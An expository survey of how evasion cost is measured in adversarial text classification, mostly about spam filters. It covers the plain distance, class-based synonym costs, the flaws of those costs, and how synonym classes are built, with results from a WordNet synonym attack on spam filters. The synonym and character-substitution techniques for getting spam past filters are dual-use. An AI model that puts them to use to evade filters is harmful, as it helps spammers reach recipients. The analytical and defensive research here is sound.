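# Distance measures that tolerate synonym and word substitution in adversarial text classification

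## How an attacker's edits to a text are priced

Adversarial text classification is the study of classifiers whose inputs come from people trying to fool them. In the usual example, a spammer rewrites an email until it gets through a filter, but still wants it to sell the product. Any account of this behaviour must therefore measure how much a rewrite sacrifices, and researchers usually do this with a distance between the original text and the altered one. Ordinary distances increase with every changed word, but some newer ones increase little or not at all when the new word serves the same purpose as the old one, as when "cash" replaces "money".

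### The filter and the ideal text

The simplest spam filters use a fixed vocabulary and record, for each word in it, 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it does not. They ignore word order and grammar. Each entry is a feature, meaning one property the classifier uses, and the whole row of ones and zeros is the feature vector, written $x$. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, built such a filter on 500 words, and it sorted about 91% of emails correctly. Vocabularies can be far larger. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, extracted almost 290,000 yes-or-no features from 500,000 Hotmail messages.

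Many such filters are linear, meaning that they give each word a score, add up the scores of the words present, and flag the email if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, a toy filter might give "money" 3 points, "winner" 1, "cash" 1 and "meeting" −2, and flag any total above 2.5. The email "Winner, claim your money" gets 4 points, so the filter flags it.

Evasion means changing a text so that a classifier that flagged it now labels it benign. The attacker starts from an ideal text, the one they would send if there were no classifier. Researchers can rarely ask spammers for that text, so they treat each spam email in a data set as the ideal text of a separate attacker. This assumption is convenient but slightly unreliable, because spam collected in the wild may already have been altered to get past an older filter.

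### The attacker's problem

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) is an early paper that models the contest between filter and attacker as a game. Each feature change has a cost, and the attacker gains a fixed amount for each spam email that gets through. The attacker edits an email only when the cheapest set of changes that would get it past the filter costs less than that gain. In the paper's experiments, the gain was 20 and each added or replaced word cost 1, so the attacker could make up to about 20 changes per email.

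On a collection with 481 spam emails, an ordinary filter missed 94 when nobody tampered with them. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add words, and 408 when the attacker could only swap words for synonyms. A filter designed to account for these edits missed 93 when words were added and 164 when synonyms were swapped. These last two results somewhat overstate how well the filter resists attack, because it was given the attacker's exact costs while the attacker still assumed it was an ordinary filter.

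Much of the later work states the attacker's side on its own. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, write it as

$$\min_{x' \,:\, g(x') = -1} c(x', x^A)$$

where $x^A$ is the ideal text, $x'$ is a candidate replacement, $g$ is the filter and −1 is its label for benign. The function $c$ is the evasion cost, a number for how far an altered text departs from the ideal text, as the attacker values it. In words: among all the texts the filter would let through, find the one that gives up least.

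An attacker model with no restriction on its edits quickly goes wrong. In an example from *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), such a model selects a meaningless message over a light rewrite that keeps the spam's content. The paper addresses this by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the edited text and the original. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two texts' numerical representations and is near 1 for similar texts. The light rewrite scored 0.992 against the original.

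An attacker who cannot see inside a spam filter has to learn by trial, for instance by sending messages to a test account and checking which ones arrive. A query budget makes the model of this attacker more realistic by limiting the number of trial texts. The limit matters because each trial may require sending a real batch of emails, and a thorough search needs many trials. In Lowd and Meek's simulations, the median search used between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried.

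The cost budget is the largest evasion cost the attacker will accept. If the best text found within the query budget exceeds it, the attacker sends the ideal text unchanged. A filter can therefore succeed by raising the evasion cost above the cost budget, even if evasion remains possible. An analyst who overestimates the cost of the attacker's edits will wrongly conclude that some attackers would give up.

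Some attackers keep editing beyond the lowest-cost text that gets past the filter. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) adds a second model for this case, in which the attacker minimises the sum of the filter's suspicion score and the evasion cost. This attacker makes extra edits when they lower the suspicion score by more than they raise the evasion cost. Both models use the evasion cost, so errors in it affect both.

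### The plain distance

Lowd and Meek proposed the evasion cost that most of this literature starts from:

$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i a_i \,|x'_i - x^A_i|$$

This is a weighted $\ell_1$ distance, called "plain distance" here. If features record only whether a word is present, the term $|x'_i - x^A_i|$ is 1 when the attacker added or removed word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The distance is then the sum of the weights $a_i$ for all the words that were added or removed.

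The weight $a_i$ expresses how much the attacker minds changing word $i$. Lowd and Meek give the example of the product's name, since removing it should hurt a sales pitch more than removing most other words. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the example of the link that a spam email is meant to deliver. They also consider a weight of zero for a feature the attacker does not care about and an infinite weight for one that must not change. If every weight is 1, the distance is the number of words added or removed. As a commercial reason for penalizing changes at all, Ke and colleagues suggest that changes to the ideal email can lower the response rate.

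The minimal evasion cost is the lowest evasion cost of any text that the classifier labels benign. For the toy filter with all weights at 1, it is 1, since deleting "money" lowers the total to 1 point. Real filters take more edits to evade. In Lowd and Meek's simulations, the texts they found that evaded the filter had median evasion costs of 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and word list, and over half had costs within 17% of the true minimum.

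Minimal evasion cost is still in use, including outside text. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed it for phishing websites in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, weighting each edit by how long it takes. A change that a phisher can make within a day counts as 1 unit, while improving something like the age of a domain counts as 4 or 8. Four kinds of classifier, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%, all had a median minimal evasion cost of 2. When the researchers doubled the weight of the quick edits for one of the four, its median rose to 4.

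The benchmark dates from 2015, so the figure of 2 is weak evidence about today's detectors. The argument behind it, however, applies to any classifier. If at least half of the detected pages can evade detection with a single edit at the lowest price on the list, the median minimal evasion cost cannot exceed that price. Minimal evasion cost therefore depends on both the classifier and the price list, so giving certain word swaps a price near zero can lower it without any change to the classifier.

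*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) points out that a defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, the attacker's budget and the value of each success. In some of its scenarios, training a classifier against attackers with a fixed cost limit was a poor defence against attackers who went after the most valuable targets.

### Loss, limit and score

So far, the distance has represented what an attacker loses. Researchers also use distances to limit which edits a robustness test allows and to score how close a finished rewrite is to its original. These purposes are easy to confuse because the formulas often look alike.

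A model of the attacker's loss has to fit the facts about attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade a system that recognises the footage. Viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large added border as long as they can follow the fight, so the attacker loses almost nothing even though the altered video is far from the original by most measures. The paper also distinguishes attackers who must preserve particular content from those who can use any content of the right kind. For a spammer who can use any suitable email, distance from one ideal text probably overstates the loss, because an entirely different email might sell the product just as well.

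The limit on edits depends on the purpose of the test. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a robustness study of text-message filters, allows at most one character to be changed in each spam keyword, so that the message keeps its meaning and the change is hard to notice. The rule does not imply that a spammer would lose money by changing two. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) treat limits in general as pass-or-fail conditions, which may concern meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. Looser conditions make an attack look stronger, and Morris and colleagues traced the reported gap between two well-known synonym attacks to this effect.

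A score describes the rewrite after the attack has produced it. *LBA* (2026), which studies attacks with small query budgets, reports the share of words changed and the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite. It also uses the language model GPT-4o to check whether the rewrite still belongs in its true category. Setting a minimum for such a score can turn it into a limit, but it still does not estimate what the attacker gave up.

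### "Money" and "cash"

To see the problem with the plain distance, suppose the attacker's ideal text is the four-word email "Winner, claim your money", every weight is 1, and the attacker must evade the toy filter.

| Text sent | Filter's total | Label | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, claim your money | 4 | spam | 0 |
| Winner, claim your | 1 | benign | 1 |
| Winner, claim your money meeting | 2 | benign | 1 |
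| Winner, claim your cash | 2 | benign | 2 |

The plain distance counts the entries that change in an email's feature vector. Replacing "money" with "cash" removes one word and adds another, so the distance is 2, while deleting "money" gives a distance of 1. The deletion therefore counts as the smaller edit, even though it leaves only a fragment of the spammer's pitch and the replacement keeps all of it. Li and Vorobeychik use the same pair of words to criticise the plain distance, along with "clearance" misspelt as "claerance".

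Changing the weights cannot make the swap smaller than the deletion unless some weight is negative. The swap deletes "money" and adds "cash", so its distance is $a_{money} + a_{cash}$, while the deletion's is $a_{money}$. Setting $a_{cash}$ to zero makes the two equal, but then adding "cash" never increases the distance, even where it replaces nothing. Setting $a_{money}$ to zero means that dropping "money" doesn't increase the distance either. Euclidean distance reduces the swap to about 1.41, which is still more than the deletion. The plain distance adds a separate term for each feature, so no term depends on two words at once.

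How much a word swap counts depends on what the features are. If the filter's vocabulary lacks "cash", swapping it in for "money" registers only as the removal of "money" and counts as 1. In the synonym experiment of Dalvi and colleagues, each feature was a position in the email and its value was the word there, so a replacement changed one feature and also counted as 1. That is half the figure in the table. Every swap still counts as a full unit, however good the synonym, so replacing many suspicious words in an email can exhaust the attacker's budget.

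The plain distance counts a synonym swap as a larger change than a deletion or insertion, which causes different errors in different uses. An attacker model built on this distance will predict that spammers delete or add words where a real spammer would use a synonym. A robustness test that allows a distance of at most 1 includes the email broken by a deletion and excludes the readable one with a synonym. Used as a score, the same distance ranks the broken email as the more faithful rewrite.

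One repair is to build a list of interchangeable words into the measure, usually as an equivalence relation on the vocabulary. An equivalence relation links every word to itself, and all its links hold in both directions. If it links "money" to "cash" and "cash" to "funds", it also links "money" to "funds". It therefore divides the vocabulary into groups of linked words, called equivalence classes, with each word in exactly one group. In a text classifier, such a group is a word class, and replacing a word with another member of its group is a within-class swap. An evasion cost that is zero or low for these swaps is a class-based cost.

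## A cost that makes swaps within a word class free

Li and Vorobeychik proposed a class-based cost in 2014. Like the plain distance, it is a sum with one term for each word in the vocabulary. The difference is that each term can compare a word with other members of its class:

$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i \; \min_{j \in F_i \,:\, x^A_j \oplus x'_j = 1} a_i \,|x'_j - x^A_i|$$

Here $x^A$ is again the ideal text, $x'$ is the altered text, and $a_i$ is the weight of word $i$. The class of word $i$, including $i$ itself, is $F_i$. The exclusive-or, $\oplus$, equals 1 when two yes-or-no values differ and 0 otherwise, so the condition under "min" restricts $j$ to the words in $F_i$ that the attacker added or removed.

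The term for word $i$ is $a_i$ times the smallest difference between the word's value in the ideal text, $x^A_i$, and the new value, $x'_j$, of any changed word in its class. If the attacker changed nothing in a class, there is no $j$ to take a minimum over, so the class's contribution has to be defined as 0. Mathematicians often define the minimum of an empty set as infinity, which would make the total infinite for an unchanged email.

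The notation is hard to read. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer could not tell what the exclusive-or term meant. The authors promised to explain it, and the final paper briefly says that the condition ensures substitution between different features "rather than simply adding features".

### The cost of four edits

Suppose that "money", "cash" and "funds" form a class, that every weight is 1, and that the ideal text contains only "money".

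If the attacker swaps "money" for "cash", the value of "money" becomes 0 and the value of "cash" becomes 1. "Money" was present in the ideal text, so its term is 0 if at least one changed word now has the value 1, as "cash" does. "Cash" and "funds" were absent, so their terms are 0 if at least one changed word now has the value 0, as "money" does, and the total cost of the swap is therefore 0.

If the attacker deletes "money" without replacing it, only the value of "money" changes, and it becomes 0. The term for "money" is then 1 and the terms for the two absent words are still 0, so the deletion has a cost of 1.

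| Edit | Class words in the new text | Plain distance | Class-based cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "money" for "cash" | cash | 2 | 0 |
| Delete "money" | none | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "money" with both others | cash, funds | 3 | 0 |
| Keep "money" and add "cash" | money, cash | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows show the intended effect of the cost, which is that a swap is now a smaller change than a deletion. For the toy filter of the previous section, this lowers the minimal evasion cost from 1 to 0, because "Winner, claim your cash" gets past the filter at cost 0. An attacker with a cost budget of 0.5 would give up under the plain distance but succeeds under this one.

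In the last row, only "cash" changes. Its new value is 1, so its own term is 1, as expected. More surprisingly, the term for "funds" adds another 1, even though "funds" is in neither text, because "cash" is the only word available to compare it with.

The exclusive-or condition causes this, but removing it would be worse. Without it, words the attacker never changed could serve as matches. "Funds" would match the former absence of "cash", so adding "cash" beside "money" would have zero cost. Deleting "cash" from an email containing both "money" and "cash" would also have zero cost, because the remaining "money" would match it. With the condition, each of these edits has a cost of 2.

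The same idea applies outside ordinary text. When a reviewer suggested that substitution might matter only for words, Li and Vorobeychik replied with the example of Unix commands. A user can view a file with "less", "more" or "cat", and copy one with "cp" or "cat". A detector that learns to recognise malicious scripts by particular commands is easy to evade if it ignores these equivalents.

In the example, "cat" can replace "less" for one purpose and "cp" for another. If each command is a feature, an equivalence relation therefore puts "less" and "cp" in the same class. Swapping one for the other would then add nothing to the distance, although it would usually break the script. Words with several meanings cause the same problem, as the next section describes.

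### What the printed formula implies

The results below come from a literal reading of the formula, and the software used in the experiments may have computed something different. For yes-or-no features, the cost of the changes within one class depends on their direction:

- If the attacker removes at least one word and adds at least one, the cost is 0, however many words change.
- If the attacker only removes words, the cost is the total weight of all class words in the ideal text, including any that remain.
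- If the attacker only adds words, the cost is the total weight of all class words missing from the ideal text, including any that are still missing.

The reason is the same as in the worked example. After a mixture of removals and additions, some changed word has the new value 0 and another has 1, so every term has a match. After removals alone, every changed word has the value 0, so each word originally present adds its full weight. After additions alone, the words originally absent do so instead. Li and Vorobeychik note in their 2018 paper that the formula reduces to the plain distance when every class contains a single word.

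Removing one word therefore allows any number of words from the same class to be added at a cost of 0. If a class has ten words and the ideal text contains one of them, 512 selections of class words have a cost of 0: the original word alone, and the 511 ways to replace it with one or more of the other nine. Only nine of those replacements are one-for-one swaps, and the other 502 replace one word with several.

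A spammer could exploit this against a linear filter. Suppose "meeting", "appointment" and "conference" form a class, each scores −2, and the ideal text contains only "appointment". Replacing "appointment" with the other two lowers the filter's total by 2 at no cost. Adding "meeting" and keeping "appointment" lowers the total by the same amount but costs 2. A spammer is unlikely to have those preferences.

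Additions on their own can produce a larger distance under the printed formula than under the plain distance. Adding "meeting" to "Winner, claim your money" gives a plain distance of 1. The printed formula gives 3 if "meeting" belongs to a class of three words, and 10 if it belongs to a class of ten. Adding all ten words also gives 10, so once the attacker has added one, adding the other nine doesn't increase the distance.

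This error matters because adding harmless words is an effective attack, as Dalvi and colleagues showed experimentally. An analyst who uses the printed formula could wrongly conclude that such attackers would exceed their cost budget. Li and Vorobeychik introduced the class-based cost to avoid underestimating attackers, and it works for swaps, but it can lead analysts to underestimate attackers who add words.

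Removals have a similar problem when the ideal text contains several words from one class. If it contains both "money" and "cash", removing only "cash" has a cost of 2, the same as removing both, whereas the plain distance would be 1.

The formula is also not symmetric. Deleting "money" from a text with no other class word costs 1, while adding it to a text with no class word costs 3. This difference comes from the number of synonyms on the list, not from the spammer's preferences. Asymmetry itself is not a flaw, since a spammer may well mind losing a word more than gaining one.

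The weights that Lowd and Meek introduced have no effect on swaps within a class. If the product's name shares a class with a misspelling of it, swapping one for the other costs 0 however large the name's weight is, so a word that must stay in the text needs a class of its own.

### A failure of the triangle inequality

A distance obeys the triangle inequality if going from one point to another directly is never longer than going through a third point. The printed formula breaks this rule. In the class of three, with every weight equal to 1:

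| From | To | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| money, cash | funds | 0 |
| funds | money | 0 |
| money, cash | money | 2 |

The direct route costs 2 and the detour costs 0, so two interchangeable texts can get different costs. For an attacker whose ideal text contains "money" and "cash", a text with only "funds" costs 0 and a text with only "money" costs 2. These two texts differ by a single within-class swap, so they should cost the same if such swaps are free. An attacker can't lower the cost by taking the detour, because the model always compares the final text with the ideal one.

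Summing only over the words that changed would solve part of the problem. "Funds" would no longer have a term when the attacker adds "cash", so the addition would cost 1, as would removing "cash" from a text with both words. But the three routes in the table would then cost 0, 0 and 1, so the triangle inequality would still fail, and one removal would still make any number of additions free. The formula would still depend only on whether some change in the opposite direction exists, not on how many there are.

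The attack that Li and Vorobeychik simulated in their 2018 paper seems closer to a proper count. It starts from a harmless email and undoes its differences from the ideal text one by one, provided the filter still labels the result benign. Before undoing a change, the search checks the changes to other words in the same class. If more of them go in the opposite direction than in the same direction, it leaves the word alone.

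If the count excludes the word under consideration, a simple swap gives 1 for both words, so the search keeps the swap. But if the attacker removed one word and added two, each added word gives 0, and the search tries to undo one of the additions, even though the printed formula would treat both as free. The pseudocode does not specify whether the count includes the word itself. If it does, the search would sometimes undo simple swaps too. It is therefore risky to treat the experimental results as exact measurements of the printed cost.

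### The version with the texts exchanged

Ke and colleagues printed the formula again in 2016, without weights and with the roles of the two texts exchanged. With the symbols used here, their version is

$$c(x^A, x') = \sum_i \; \min_{j \in F_i \,:\, x'_j \oplus x^A_j = 1} |x^A_j - x'_i|$$

Each term now compares a word's value in the altered text with the old values of the changed words. In effect, this is the 2014 cost of the reverse edit, from the altered text back to the ideal one.

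Of the four edits in the worked example, only the deletion changes in cost, from 1 to 3. "Money" is the only changed word, and its old value was 1. All three words in the class are absent from the altered text, so each of the three terms is 1. In a class of ten, deleting the only class word in an email would have a cost of 10.

Ke and colleagues also explain the exclusive-or condition differently. They say it guarantees that features are substituted "instead of only being deleted", whereas the 2014 paper refers to additions. Both explanations are partly right, since the condition prevents unchanged words from making either additions or deletions free.

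The exchange could matter in practice because Ke and colleagues used this cost to score people trying to get emails past a filter (the experiment is described in a later section). If their program followed the printed version, it penalised some deletions far more heavily than the plain distance would have.

### An adjustable price for swaps

A cleaner class-based cost counts the changes within each class. The version below is an illustration and does not come from the papers discussed here. Let $r$ be the number of words from a class that the attacker removes, and $s$ the number from the same class that the attacker adds. The cost for that class is

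$$|r - s| + p \cdot \min(r, s), \qquad 0 \le p \le 2$$

Each class has $\min(r, s)$ one-for-one swaps, which cost $p$ each, and $|r - s|$ leftover removals or additions, which cost 1 each. The total cost is the sum over all classes. An analyst who thinks some classes matter more to the attacker can multiply each class's cost by its own weight.

For the four edits in the worked example, the costs are:

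| Edit | $r$ | $s$ | Cost | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "money" for "cash" | 1 | 1 | $p$ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Delete "money" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "money" with both others | 1 | 2 | $1+p$ | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Keep "money" and add "cash" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $p = 2$, the cost is $r + s$, which is the plain distance. A swap then has the same cost as one deletion plus one addition.

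When $p = 0$, the cost is $|r - s|$, the change in the class total, meaning the number of class words present in the text. If an email contains one of the three words, an attacker can swap it for either of the others at no cost, but adding a second costs 1. In the class of ten, the number of free selections falls from 512 to 10. Li and Vorobeychik also use class totals as features in one of their filters, which is described in a later section.

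When $p = 1$, the cost equals the larger of $r$ and $s$, so a swap counts as one edit. This matches the synonym experiment of Dalvi and colleagues. When $p$ is below 1, a swap counts for less than a deletion.

The formula can also be written as a weighted average of the two extreme cases:

$$|r-s| + p \cdot \min(r,s) = \left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)|r-s| + \frac{p}{2}\,(r+s)$$

To check this, note that $r + s$ equals $|r-s| + 2\min(r,s)$. Substituting that into the right-hand side gives the left-hand side.

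This form makes the triangle inequality easy to prove. The plain distance $r+s$ satisfies it, and so does $|r-s|$, because it is the ordinary distance between the two texts' class totals. Both weights are non-negative when $p$ is between 0 and 2, and adding distances with non-negative weights preserves the inequality. Summing over classes preserves it for the same reason.

The upper limit of 2 is necessary because deleting "money" and adding "cash" cost 1 each. If a swap cost more than 2, these two steps would have a lower total cost than the swap, and the triangle inequality would fail again. $p$ also cannot be negative, because the attacker could then lower the total cost by making swaps.

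In the earlier counterexample, going from "money" and "cash" to "funds" now has cost $1 + p$, and going from "funds" to "money" has cost $p$. Going directly from "money" and "cash" to "money" has cost 1, which never exceeds the $1 + 2p$ total for the route through "funds". The costs of reaching "funds" and "money" also differ by only $p$, the cost of swapping one for the other.

### When free swaps are too generous

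Setting $p$ to 0 lets an attacker make 40 swaps within a word class without increasing the distance, a drawback that better counting doesn't remove. Ignoring swaps may be realistic for a few good synonyms, but small losses in fluency or persuasiveness can add up, and a text full of misspellings may put readers off.

In the exchange published by NeurIPS, a reviewer of the 2014 paper expected that beyond some amount of substitution even gullible readers would stop believing the email, and suggested a threshold or a non-linear cost. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the definition of the classes should account for this in practice, and that the cost budget represented the point at which an attacker gives up.

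The second part of the reply doesn't work for free swaps, because a cost budget cannot limit edits that add nothing to the cost. If each swap has a positive cost $p$, a budget of 5 allows at most 10 swaps when $p = 0.5$ and at most 50 when $p = 0.1$. The first part is more reasonable, since narrower classes would leave only very good substitutes, but even those may not be equally good in every sentence.

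The cost assigned to a swap also affects what an analyst concludes about a filter. For the toy filter, swapping "money" for "cash" costs $p$, while deleting "money" or adding "meeting" costs 1, so the minimal evasion cost is the smaller of $p$ and 1. By choosing $p$, the analyst can set this result anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing the filter.

The limit that Allagan and colleagues derived from the lowest-cost permitted edit applies here to emails that can get past the filter with a single swap. When $p = 0$, it also applies to emails that need many swaps, because any number of swaps has a total cost of 0. The minimal evasion cost is then the same for a filter that fails after one swap and one that fails only after 40. The choice of $p$ is therefore important, and a later section discusses it.

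Free swaps also conflict with the evasion cost that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) assume in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. Their attacker weighs the suspicion score against this cost, which is 0 only for an unchanged text and always increases with Euclidean distance from the ideal text.

A swap cost of 0 violates the first assumption. Any swap cost below 1 violates the second, because a swap has a lower cost than a deletion but a greater Euclidean distance from the ideal text. The second assumption is therefore incompatible with a class-based cost, which is meant to treat a swap as the smaller change.

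If the filter is linear, this type of attacker gains from swapping one word for another when the swap lowers the suspicion score by more than $p$. When $p = 0$, the attacker replaces each word with the least suspicious member of its class, even if the email would already have got through. A small positive $p$ stops the attacker from making swaps that barely lower the score.

Setting $p$ above 0 also preserves part of a guarantee for finding low-cost evasions. As Li and Vorobeychik point out, Lowd and Meek's search finds a text whose cost is at most twice the minimum when the filter is linear, the features are yes-or-no, and the cost is the plain distance. The plain distance of an edit is at most $2/p$ times its adjustable cost, and the ratio is largest when the edit consists only of swaps. A text found by the original search therefore has an adjustable cost of at most $4/p$ times the minimum.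 For $p = 0.5$, this gives a weak limit of 8 times the minimum. At $p = 0$ there is no limit, because the minimum may be 0 while the search returns a text with a positive cost. A search designed for word classes might do much better.

An analyst can also count swaps within a word class separately from other changes, which avoids having to choose a relative weight for them. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), which was motivated by problems in computational biology, defines an "adversarial synonym" as an input that receives the attacker's target label and stays within chosen bounds of the original. The distance from the original can consist of several numbers, each with its own bound. For word classes, one number could be the count of swaps and another the count of leftover removals and additions. A robustness test might then allow ten swaps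 but only one leftover removal or addition.

Two bounds are enough for a test of this kind, which only has to decide whether an edit is permitted, but not for a model of the attacker's loss. To predict whether a spammer would make three swaps or delete one word, the analyst has to compare the two on a single scale of cost.

### Repeated and missing words

All these costs depend on what the feature vector records. Suppose an email contains "money" three times and the attacker changes one occurrence to "cash". With yes-or-no features, "money" is still present and "cash" is new, so the edit counts as an addition. It costs 2 under the printed formula and 1 under the adjustable one, whatever the value of $p$. If the attacker changes all three occurrences, the edit counts as a swap and can cost less, at 0 under the printed formula and $p$ under the adjustable one.

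Word counts solve this problem for the adjustable cost. If $r$ and $s$ are word counts, changing one occurrence of "money" to "cash" costs $p$, and changing all three costs $3p$.

The printed formula doesn't extend easily to word counts. Its exclusive-or applies only to yes-or-no values, and reading it as "the count changed" gives odd results. Suppose "money" and "cash" are the only words in their class, and the attacker replaces two of three occurrences of "money" with "cash". The count for "money" falls from 3 to 1, and the count for "cash" rises from 0 to 2. The formula compares each word's old count with the closest new count in the class, which is 2 for "money" and 1 for "cash". Each difference is 1, so the edit has a total cost of 2, even though both replacements were within the class.

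Words missing from the filter's vocabulary cause a different error. A swap to one of these words still registers as a deletion, so both class-based costs are 1, even though the attacker has made a within-class swap. Li and Vorobeychik were most concerned about this kind of swap, since they argue that filters with small vocabularies give attackers more substitutes to choose from. To measure its cost correctly, the analyst has to use a larger vocabulary than the filter's, with classes that include words the filter ignores.

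## How synonym and letter-substitution classes are built

Every class-based cost needs a list of interchangeable words. Li and Vorobeychik suggest using synonyms or words that differ in up to $k$ letters, and their main 2014 experiments used classes with up to two changed letters. Other researchers have used thesauruses, numerical representations of meaning, and tables of characters or sounds that people confuse. Most of these sources give each word its own substitution set, a list of permitted replacements. Because substitution sets can overlap and word classes cannot, an analyst who wants classes has to decide where to divide the sets.

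### Synonyms from a thesaurus

WordNet is a lexical database that groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, one for each concept. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, give the example of the noun "car", which belongs to five sets. The set for a four-wheeled motor vehicle also contains "automobile" and "motorcar", while the set for a cabin that carries people contains "elevator car". Each set also links to more general terms, or hypernyms, such as "motor vehicle".

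A good substitute has to match the original word's part of speech and sense, which can both vary from sentence to sentence. "Jump", for example, can be a noun or a verb. A word's class, however, stays the same in every sentence. Merging all the synonym sets that contain "car" would make "automobile" and "elevator car" interchangeable, while keeping the sets separate would put "car" in several classes at once, which an equivalence relation doesn't allow. Treating each sense as a separate feature would avoid this, but a program would then have to identify the right sense in every email, and such programs make mistakes.

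Karlberger and colleagues used WordNet to attack Bayesian spam filters. These filters estimate a spam probability for each word from how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email, then combine the probabilities of the words in a message. The researchers trained one such filter, SpamAssassin, on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate emails, then looked up the spam probability of each word in the email they wanted to disguise.

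When a word's probability exceeded a threshold, the program identified its part of speech and tried to select the WordNet synonym set with the right sense. If it couldn't, it considered every set with the right part of speech. Hypernyms were also candidates. The program then inserted either the least suspicious candidate or a random one. In one version, if a very suspicious word had no better substitute, the program disguised it by changing a character, for example "i" to "1".

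The attack works only if the victim's filter and the attacker's filter treat roughly the same words as signs of spam. This overlap seems plausible because the vocabulary of spam changed slowly. In three archives from 2006, on average 79% to 81% of one month's 100 most common words were also among the 100 most common in another month.

For the test, Karlberger and colleagues took 100 spam messages from May 2007. They removed all headers except the subject line, converted the messages to plain text, and corrected words that the spammers had already disguised. The table shows how many of the 100 messages each filter missed.

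| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 60% threshold, least suspicious substitute, some characters changed | 32 | 56 | 23 |
| 60% threshold, least suspicious substitute | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| 60% threshold, random substitute | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| 80% threshold, least suspicious substitute | 30 | 46 | 22 |

DSPAM missed more than twice as many messages as before, while the other two filters missed only five to eight more. Synonyms alone accounted for nearly all the change. With only 100 messages, differences of two or three between versions mean little.

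SpamAssassin resisted better because it also checks other evidence, such as whether a message links to a known spam site. A single link sometimes added more than 10 points to a message's score, and 5 are enough to flag it. SpamAssassin's Bayesian component did much worse than the table suggests. The share of messages it gave its highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share it gave its lowest rose from 10% to 25%. A spammer who also changed the links might therefore have got many more messages through.

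WordNet gave the attacker few synonyms to choose from. At the 60% threshold, the program tried to replace an average of 36 words per message and found an average of 1.92 synonyms per word, with none for 23% of the words. At the 80% threshold, the averages were 19 words and 1.65 synonyms, with none for 29% of the words. Brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms, and WordNet doesn't list misspelt words.

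Some of the substitutes were also poor. The program replaced "link" with "nexus", "go" with "locomote" and "embarrass" with "stymie". In an advertisement for a slimming product, it turned "weight loss results" into "weight passing results", probably because "loss" and "passing" can both refer to a death. A class-based cost that made all these swaps free would put the damaged advertisement at distance zero from the original. Poor substitutes may also have left some messages that got past DSPAM of little use to a spammer. Karlberger and colleagues suggest generating several versions and having a person pick the ones that sound reasonable.

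### Neighbours in an embedding

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Nearby words can then serve as substitutes, including for words that a thesaurus omits. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, define the substitution set of a word $w$ as its $k$ nearest words, leaving out any at a distance of $\delta$ or more. If $v(w)$ is the vector of $w$, this means

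$$S(w) = \{\,w' : w' \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest to } w \text{ and } \lVert v(w) - v(w')\rVert < \delta\,\}$$

Limiting the number of substitutes to $k$ prevents a word in a crowded part of the embedding from having hundreds of them, and limiting their distance to $\delta$ prevents an isolated word from getting distant substitutes.

Wang and colleagues chose $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$ by experiment. They warn that small values exclude good synonyms and large ones include words that are not close synonyms. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, used $k = 8$ and the same $\delta$. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875.

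The main problem with ordinary embeddings is that they place antonyms close together. In GloVe, a widely used embedding, the five nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) explain in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that such words appear in nearly identical contexts. A restaurant review may call the food either expensive or inexpensive, with the same words around it. If a class were built from these vectors, a spammer could replace "cheap" with "expensive" without increasing the measured distance, even though the swap reverses the meaning.

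Mrkšić and colleagues proposed counter-fitting, which adjusts existing vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. With $d$ for the old distance between two words and $d'$ for the new one, both defined as 1 minus cosine similarity, the method looks for new vectors that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d') \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' \;+\; \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max(0,\, d' - d)$$

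The antonym term penalises antonym pairs whose vectors are less than a right angle apart. The synonym term penalises any distance between listed synonyms. The last term penalises increases in distance between words that were originally close, to preserve most of what the embedding had captured about words on neither list.

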